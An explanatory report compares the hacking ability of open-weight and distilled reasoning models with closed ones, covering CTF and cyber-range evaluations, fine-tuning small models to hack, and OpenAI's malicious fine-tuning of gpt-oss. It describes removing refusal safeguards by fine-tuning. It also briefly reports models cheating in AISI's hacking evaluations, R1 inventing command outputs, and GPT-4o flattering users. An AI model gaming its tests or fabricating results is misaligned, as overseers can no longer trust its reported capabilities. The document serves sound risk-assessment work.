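# How well open-weight and distilled reasoning models can hack, and how far they trail closed models

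## Open weights, reasoning models and tests of hacking skill

An AI language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly each unit of a network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. If a model is closed, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to it, which is how nearly everyone uses Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published online, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and alter it. American and European companies have released some open-weight models, but the strongest have mostly come from China since the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025.

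Most open-weight models are not strictly "open source", though people often call them that. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the strict definition also covers training data and code, which most developers don't release.

Two government bodies do much of the testing of how well such models can hack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023 and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs similar tests and sometimes works with AISI. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the general ability of open and closed models with an index that combines 39 benchmarks.

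### What publication allows, and what it rules out

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Few universities, small companies or poorer countries could pay that. They can instead take a model with published weights, adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, and run it on their own machines so that sensitive data stay on site. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, also lists commercial advantages. Users pay only for computing, and no provider can change or withdraw a model that their product depends on.

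Researchers also need the weights to study a model's internals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, mention the independent safety research that became possible after DeepSeek released R1. Another argument for open weights is political. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts it as a benefit that they spread the capacity to build, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

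Developers cannot take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy of a model, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find another copy.

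Developers also can't monitor or ban people who run an open-weight model themselves. A closed model runs on machines its developer controls, so the developer sees every request. It can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who attack other people's systems. De Gregorio reviews standard measures, including rate limits, access controls and watermarks, and concludes that they become largely irrelevant once people run the model themselves. Investigators also find it harder to trace an attack to a particular model.

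After a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove that tendency, and people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards removed this way. AISI found in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that even training methods designed to withstand such tampering fail within minutes.

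A sturdier defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In a study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, but the study dealt with biology. Attackers need much of the same knowledge about software as programmers and defenders, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can make a model less useful to attackers without making it less useful to everyone else. For hacking, it is therefore safest to assume that anyone can use all the capabilities an open-weight model has when it is released.

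### Reasoning models and distillation

Until late 2024, most language models began their answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a chain of thought, where it can break the problem into steps, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train models to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the training reinforces the working that led to correct answers. Reasoning models need more computing than their predecessors, both in training and in use. They have improved most in fields where a machine can verify success, and hacking is largely such a field because an attacker either gets in or doesn't.

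Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The teacher generates answers to a set of problems, and the student is trained to produce the same text. This can be cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself advance the best models, but it can spread their abilities to other models. The teacher can be a closed model, because its customers can collect its answers.

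### How a model becomes a hacking agent

A model only produces text, so to attack a computer it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model a task and some tools, typically a command line and a Python interpreter on an isolated machine. The model writes a little reasoning and then a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, such as a file listing or an error message, to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. A long attack can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so some scaffolds replace the older text with a summary.

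Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that the pairing of model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attacked and defended at the same time. A hacking score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, so two evaluators can get quite different scores for the same model.

The limit is usually a token budget. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the budget caps how many of them the model may read and write in one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how much this cap affects scores. For hacking they used AISI's results for ten closed models on 71 puzzles, with five attempts at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They wanted to know whether scores had levelled off by the time the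 tokens ran out, and calculated

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $y(B)$ is the average score at the full budget $B$, in per cent. The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and the division converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. A model counted as still improving if $g$ was at least one percentage point. All ten were. The bar is low, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to clear it, but the result still means that even 50 million tokens did not show the most these models could do. A small budget can also hide the difference between a good model and a better one, because newer models solved harder puzzles when they had room to keep trying.

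Budget and scaffold are both part of elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation makes the score too low, and evaluators can't reliably detect this from the score alone. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because users can retrain them as well as build better scaffolds, and can keep doing both long after the evaluator publishes a result. AISI thought its July 2026 figures probably understated the open-weight models slightly, since it had not tuned its setup to them.

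### The tests, from puzzles to networks

Tests that only ask questions about security are cheap to run but a poor measure of hacking ability. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that leading models scored about 70% on such tests but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in multi-step contests against an opponent. The two percentages are not on a common scale, so the size of the gap means little, but the gap does suggest that a model can know what an attack is without being able to carry one out.

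The most common practical test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, which security professionals have long used for training and competitions. The organiser hides a secret string, the "flag", in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to break in and submit the string, so a program can mark the result. The puzzles may involve websites, cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. One public collection, Cybench, has become a standard test among AI companies. AISI has its own set of short tasks, which it grades by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Of the 70 tasks it used to compare models over time, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

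CTFs are artificial because somebody designed each one to have a solution. Reproducing a known vulnerability, a flaw already found in real software, is closer to real work. In CyberGym, a large benchmark of this kind, the model receives a program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to construct an input that triggers it. The codebases are large, and nobody has tidied them up for a contest. But unlike someone searching for new flaws, the model is told that a flaw exists and roughly what it is.

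Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to give an attacker control they should not have. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. Getting from a crash to that point can be much harder than causing the crash, because modern software has several layers of protection against it. ExploitBench, which CAISI and AISI used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit.

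Real intrusions chain many such actions together, so evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps in sequence. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute first adapted public CTFs but found them too simple, too unrealistic and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, AISI estimates. A model's score is the number of steps it completes, so a failed attack still yields information. AISI has a second range with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models performed on the two ranges. Unlike puzzles, ranges make it hard to tell why a model failed. If it stalls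 after step 11, it may have lacked the hacking skill for step 12 or lost track of a long plan.

Even the ranges are easier than a well-run network. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Most published results come from versions with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. When Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview completed a range in 2026, AISI therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon solve nearly all the CTFs. AISI has since taken a step in that direction by adding three ranges with stronger security measures, which it used in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude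 Mythos 5* (2026).

In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so some successes may be due more to loopholes in the tests than to skill.

### Lag

Most of these faults affect open and closed models alike, which is one reason to look at the gap between their scores as well as the scores themselves. The usual measure of this gap is lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. On AISI's short tasks, for example, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro lagged by five months, because it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

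AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. While only closed models have a given ability, their developers can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Defenders with access to those models can use them to look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can have the ability without the safeguards. A shorter lag leaves less time for fixes, and big organisations often take months to update their software.

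An estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones applies only to the test it is based on. The same V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time at hacking. Evaluators also have several ways of converting scores into months, and these can give different results. An estimate of the lag in general ability can't be used as an estimate of the lag in hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used Epoch AI's index to put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, but that index combines benchmarks from many fields, and a model can trail by less in one field than in another.

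## Early 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the small models distilled from it

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had not released the model's weights or most of its training method. DeepSeek published R1's weights, a paper on how it trained the model, and six smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. R1 was only moderately good at hacking. But the paper gave other researchers a method for improving open-weight models on any task with a checkable result, and within months some were using it to train models to hack.

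### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers by comparing mathematical results with known ones or running code against test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek chose not to score the answers with a neural network because, in long training runs, models tend to find and exploit errors in that kind of scoring.

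The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns the reward $r_i$, its score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore scores $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure scores $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training makes the text of the two successful attempts considerably more likely and the text of the six failures somewhat less likely. The algorithm limits how much a single update can exploit any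 one attempt, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second network of similar size to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves enough memory and computing that smaller research groups can use it. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. In hacking tasks, a model that never captures a flag can't learn to do so with GRPO unless it gets easier tasks or some reward for partial progress.

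During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. The answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. It also added general questions and trained the model to be helpful and harmless. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME.

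The reasoning questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and most had a single answer that the model could give without taking any actions. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as calculators or search engines. They had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. Hacking requires tools, and attempts are often slow to check, so there was reason to doubt that R1's gains would carry over to it.

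### What distillation passed on

R1 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, but its six distilled versions are much smaller. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists them. Four are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two on Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned these models to reproduce solutions written by R1, including the reasoning steps.

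Distillation gives a small model much more information per problem than reinforcement learning does, because the model sees every step of a solution rather than only whether its own attempt worked. It can therefore learn from problems that it would never have solved by itself. R1's solutions may also be better teaching material than human ones because, as Guo and colleagues point out, people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led them to an answer. The distilled models reasoned better than the standard versions of the models they came from.

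During distillation, the smaller model learns only by imitating R1's written solutions. It can pick up the habit of checking a result or abandoning a dead end, but it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which may differ from R1's. R1 couldn't use tools, so its solutions also showed little about how to run a command and respond to the output.

The clearest hacking result for a distilled model comes from a slightly later release. In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 and distilled the new version, R1-0528, into Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this distilled model on Cybench's 40 puzzles and on AutoPenBench's 33 tasks in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Given three attempts at each task, it solved three Cybench puzzles and one AutoPenBench task. Qwen3-32B,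 which is four times the size and had no distillation from R1, solved two puzzles and three tasks under the same conditions. Distillation from R1 had not made a small model a capable hacking agent, though with so few successes the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How R1 did on hacking tests

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested the full R1 on 70 CTF challenges in which the target is itself an AI system. In many of them, the task is to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret. The models wrote Python code in a notebook and had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt. R1 solved 29 challenges at least once and succeeded in 26.9% of its attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges and succeeding in 46.9% of attempts, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 39 and 34.3%. R1 was closer to these closed models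 than to the next-best open-weight model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, which solved seven challenges and succeeded in 1% of attempts.

This is a respectable result, but the test favours skill with language. Leading models succeeded in about half their attempts to trick other models with text, but even the best scored below 26% on challenges that required exploiting the underlying system.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary hacking. It recreates 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid between $10 and $30,485. In the exploit task, the agent receives a description of a flaw and has to write an attack that works on the vulnerable version but fails on the repaired one. The researchers ran R1 and four other models in a simple scaffold, with up to three attempts of 50 model calls each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the most flaws, 67.5%,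 and the lowest-scoring model exploited 37.5%, so R1 exploited at least 15 of the 40. When agents had to find a flaw without a description, the best of the eight in the study succeeded only 12.5% of the time. In early 2025, then, both open and closed models could often exploit a flaw described to them, but they rarely found one themselves.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides penetration tests of 12 vulnerable web systems into stages to find where attacks fail. Security professionals wrote reference answers for its 346 tasks. Nine models, including R1 and DeepSeek-V3, averaged about 0.25 out of 1 at choosing which weakness to attack next and at writing the exploit. An attack needs several such steps in a row, so these failures compound. Two fully autonomous penetration-testing agents completed 3% and 6% of whole attacks.

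On the CyberMetric quiz, which tests security knowledge, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues recorded 88% for R1-0528 and 87% for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5. But they published no results for R1-0528 on practical tasks, which are a better guide to hacking ability.

### Why better mathematics brought little gain on long tasks

DeepSeek built R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on the same base model, so comparing them helps to isolate the effect of reasoning training. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compared them on 76 tasks involving cyberattacks, software engineering, AI research and a model's ability to copy itself to other machines. METR had timed human experts on most of the tasks, which allowed it to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which each model would succeed half the time. The estimate was about 35 minutes for R1 and 33 for V3. By contrast, R1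 had beaten V3 by 30 and 38 percentage points on two benchmarks that resemble programming competitions.

METR's observations suggest why so little of this advantage survived. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR had to adapt its scaffold to pick commands out of the model's text. Sometimes R1 wrote a command in the middle of its reasoning and then made up the output. It also recovered poorly from errors, and kept debugging faulty code when it might have done better to start again. A model solving a mathematics problem can reread its own working, but a hacking agent has to find out what state another machine is in, and if it makes up a command's output, it plans its next steps from false information about that machine.

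METR repeated its estimates in June 2025 with a larger set of tasks. This time R1's estimate was 26.9 minutes and V3's was 18.5, which looks like a more useful improvement, but the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 14 to 51 minutes for R1 and 9 to 35 for V3. R1-0528 reached 31 minutes. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month after the original R1, reached 54 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 92. These figures cover general work at a computer, not hacking alone.

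Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones were rough at this time. In March, METR put the best open-weight models level with the best models of seven months earlier. It also found R1 slightly better than o1-preview, which came out only four months before R1.

Kong and colleagues tested the value of reasoning by running three models on Cybench and AutoPenBench with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning didn't change any model's score on Cybench. On AutoPenBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved nine tasks with reasoning and six without, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three with it and five without, and Qwen3-32B solved three with it and four without. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the agents had only 15 turns per attempt on Cybench and 30 on AutoPenBench. The results show only that thinking for longer doesn't automatically make a model better at hacking, not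 that reasoning is useless for it.

More likely, R1 was weak because DeepSeek had trained it to answer questions rather than to act. METR thought even basic post-training for tool use might improve it considerably. DeepSeek also expected to fix the problem in its next version, and by 2026 it had made a lot of progress. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro passed 67% of 30 programming tasks taken from the company's own engineering work, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek chose and marked those tasks itself, but they require the kind of work with files, commands and error messages that R1 did badly.

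### Small models trained to hack

Other researchers tried to fix this by training small open-weight models directly on hacking tasks. Their main problem was finding training data. People who solve CTFs often publish writeups, but these leave out most of the failed commands and output that an agent has to deal with, and the systems attacked in them have often gone offline.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) got around the problem by simulating the computer. They collected 6,188 writeups from 543 competitions and had two copies of DeepSeek's V3-0324 model act out the solutions. One played a contestant who had not seen the writeup. The other could see it and played the terminal, inventing plausible output and giving small hints when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept only the 9,464 transcripts that reached the correct flag and passed several other checks, and used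 them to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

They then tested the models on real puzzles from three collections: InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The scaffold allowed 40 turns. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 71 of the 323 puzzles (22.0%) before this training and 108 (33.4%) afterwards. The smallest model, a quarter of that size, improved from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above the larger model's score before training.

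The same team then replaced the simulated terminals with real ones. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 658 archived challenges into working, isolated systems. V3-0324 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder attacked these systems, sometimes with a writeup as a hint, and the team again kept the successful attempts. Training on 486 of these transcripts raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 31.9%, almost as much as Cyber-Zero had achieved with nearly 20 times as many. Scores rose as the team added transcripts and had not levelled off at 486.

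The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved in the CTF-Dojo comparison.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 puzzles) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (open-weight) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
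| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | 81.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

On Cybench, Cyber-Zero's best model solved seven puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twelve. The Cyber-Zero paper describes its model as matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which somewhat overstates the result. Their overall scores are fairly close, but those scores depend heavily on the high-school puzzles, where all the better models score above 80%.

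More surprisingly, both trained models scored higher overall than V3-0324, their teacher. A student model is usually limited to roughly its teacher's level, but V3-0324 had help from human writeups and the researchers discarded its failures, so the training transcripts were better than its unaided work. The training required no closed model, and the team avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because of restrictions on using their outputs for training. This result is relevant to the later dispute over Chinese developers' alleged distillation of American models, because it shows that at least some hacking skill can spread through public writeups and open-weight teachers alone.

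Kong and colleagues used GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1, on the distilled 8-billion-parameter model that had done badly in their tests. From more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice systems, they extracted about 14,000 steps, each with a command and its output, and had another model supply the reasoning that might have led to the command. They first rewarded the 8-billion-parameter model for choosing the same command as the human expert. It then practised on live InterCode-CTF puzzles, making four attempts at each, and GRPO compared whole attempts with one another. Capturing the flag earned 1 point and each valid command that ran successfully earned 0.1, so the model could learn something from a puzzle even when all four attempts failed.

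After training, the model, now called Pentest-R1, solved eight of the 33 AutoPenBench tasks, up from one, and six of the 40 Cybench puzzles, up from three. Each stage alone brought a smaller gain, and simply imitating the walkthroughs brought none. The whole project ran on two Nvidia H100 processors, which a university department could afford to rent.

Pentest-R1 also did well against closed models. On AutoPenBench it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved seven tasks, and came just behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved nine. On Cybench it tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15%, but each attempt was limited to 15 turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30% in the CTF-Dojo comparison, which allowed 40 turns and used a different scaffold, so the shorter limit probably hid much of its advantage.

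Later work has reported much higher scores. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 1,000 walkthroughs raised its AutoPenBench score to 72.72% (24 of the 33 tasks), more than double its score without fine-tuning. The scaffold probably explains part of the improvement over earlier results, because if "more than double" means less than triple, the model scored at least 24% even before fine-tuning, compared with 9% to 12% in Kong and colleagues' tests. The survey concludes that small specialist models can match or beat much larger general ones at lower cost, and it describes a shift from imitating human demonstrations towards reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, as in R1.

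That conclusion depends on which general models the specialists are compared with, and the comparisons from 2025 dated quickly. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues recorded 46% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025. About a month earlier, the best Cyber-Zero model, with 14 billion parameters, had reached 20%. The two studies used different scaffolds, but that can't account for most of the difference, because the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 10% in one and 5% in the other. R1 has also fallen far behind newer open-weight models such as V4-Pro. The gains from specialised training may hold up better than the scores. Training on 486 transcripts in one study and 9,464 in the other raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by roughly ten percentage points, but neither study tried the same training on an open-weight model as large as R1.

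## August 2025: OpenAI tests the worst case before releasing gpt-oss

The projects that trained small models to hack had modest budgets and used models that were poor at using tools. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran a similar experiment with far greater resources on gpt-oss-120b, which it was about to release. It published the model on 5 August, along with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had trained it, unlike R1, to browse the web, run Python and call other tools, using reinforcement learning similar to that behind its closed model o3.

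An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing unsafe requests or to make it better at causing harm. Developers had usually judged the danger of a release by how often the published model refused such requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this understates the risk. They therefore tried to do what such an attacker would do, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

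OpenAI wanted to know whether retraining could bring gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is High if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI judged that every model it had evaluated was still well below that level in hacking.

### How OpenAI retrained the model

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

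OpenAI first produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. It then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The hacking version trained on 264 CTF puzzles in cryptography, websites, reverse engineering and other standard topics. The puzzles were at high-school or university level, or had no assigned level. The model worked in an isolated terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that held solutions or source code for the puzzles to prevent cheating. OpenAI used Cybench to decide when to stop training and saved a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

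According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each model made 16 attempts at each puzzle, and OpenAI used these to calculate pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. This measure is generous, since a model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in ten has a pass@12 of $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model had to break into an online shop by exploiting several weaknesses and moving between machines. The easy ones required shorter chains of actions, such as gaining higher privileges on a small network. OpenAI expected a security professional could complete all five.

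### What the extra training achieved

On the professional puzzles, the version trained to hack scored three percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss-120b, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of the five ranges without help. The model card reports that supplying a rough plan of the attack made no difference, while the paper implies that it produced some successes.

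Removing refusals did not improve the model's results in the hacking tests, because the original model had never refused a task in them. Browsing barely helped either. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something that helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most failures had little to do with security. The model started commands that ran too long, mishandled its tools, guessed at the flag or abandoned a promising approach too early. METR had seen related weaknesses in R1, but gpt-oss had already had extensive training in tool use, and Wallace and colleagues thought this was why training on 264 more puzzles changed so little. That earlier training may also explain why Cyber-Zero improved Qwen3-32B by training it on transcripts of successful attacks, while OpenAI saw no improvement when it trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by an internal precursor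 of o3. Having the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best didn't help much either. None of these additional methods raised scores by more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, OpenAI fitted a curve to its results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its failures. Suppose $p$ is 5%. If every attempt were independent, $\alpha$ would be 1 and a score of 75% would take about 27 attempts. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would take about 730. OpenAI estimated that the real model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching open-source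 code on private machines, where nobody sees the failures. On someone else's live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, given its capabilities and how it compared with existing open-weight models.

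### How well the argument holds up

For hacking, the study supports only the first of those reasons. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking in biology, but in the hacking tests it compared gpt-oss only with its own o3. It said o3 was a sufficient yardstick because even the most capable released models were well below High. That is reasonable for judging whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms, but it doesn't show whether attackers got a better tool than the ones they could already download. CAISI published scores for gpt-oss later in 2025 that help fill this gap.

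The result also depends on a threshold that outsiders can't check. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. It received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. METR (2025), which made 17 of the 22, thought OpenAI had at least partly dealt with all six that METR considered urgent. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, likely threats and available safeguards. It later added that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

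OpenAI had asked METR for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, not whether releasing the model was a good idea. Reviewers also recommended a stronger scaffold for all the tests, but OpenAI declined because its partial trials suggested little gain. The paper nevertheless lists simple scaffolds among its limitations and cites work in which agents did better by tracking a plan and delegating parts of it.

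A more serious weakness is that the test assumed an attacker with only a few million dollars to spend, about the cost of the original training run. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or roughly $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations, and some of those attackers work for states, which can spend far more. States may also have better training data. OpenAI's training puzzles included plenty of cryptography but no zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about. An intelligence agency may have a private collection of them. METR noted that attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed were outside the scope of its review.

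Few attackers can match OpenAI's skill at reinforcement learning. A state with the money and staff to improve gpt-oss substantially might prefer to start from a stronger model. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about the risk from criminals and small companies in August 2025, but weaker evidence about the risk from states.

The date of OpenAI's test matters because the best closed models improved quickly afterward. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed recent gains particularly to models working on their own for longer. Nobody outside the company could copy that training exactly, so the jump doesn't show that gpt-oss could have improved as much. But gpt-oss had been held back partly by poor persistence,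 which evidently did not take years to fix. Attackers can apply new training methods to old weights, so an estimate of the worst case can become too low after release.

In August 2025, any model that trailed o3 at hacking was below OpenAI's High rating, because o3 itself was below it. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Trailing the best closed models therefore no longer shows that an open-weight model is below High.

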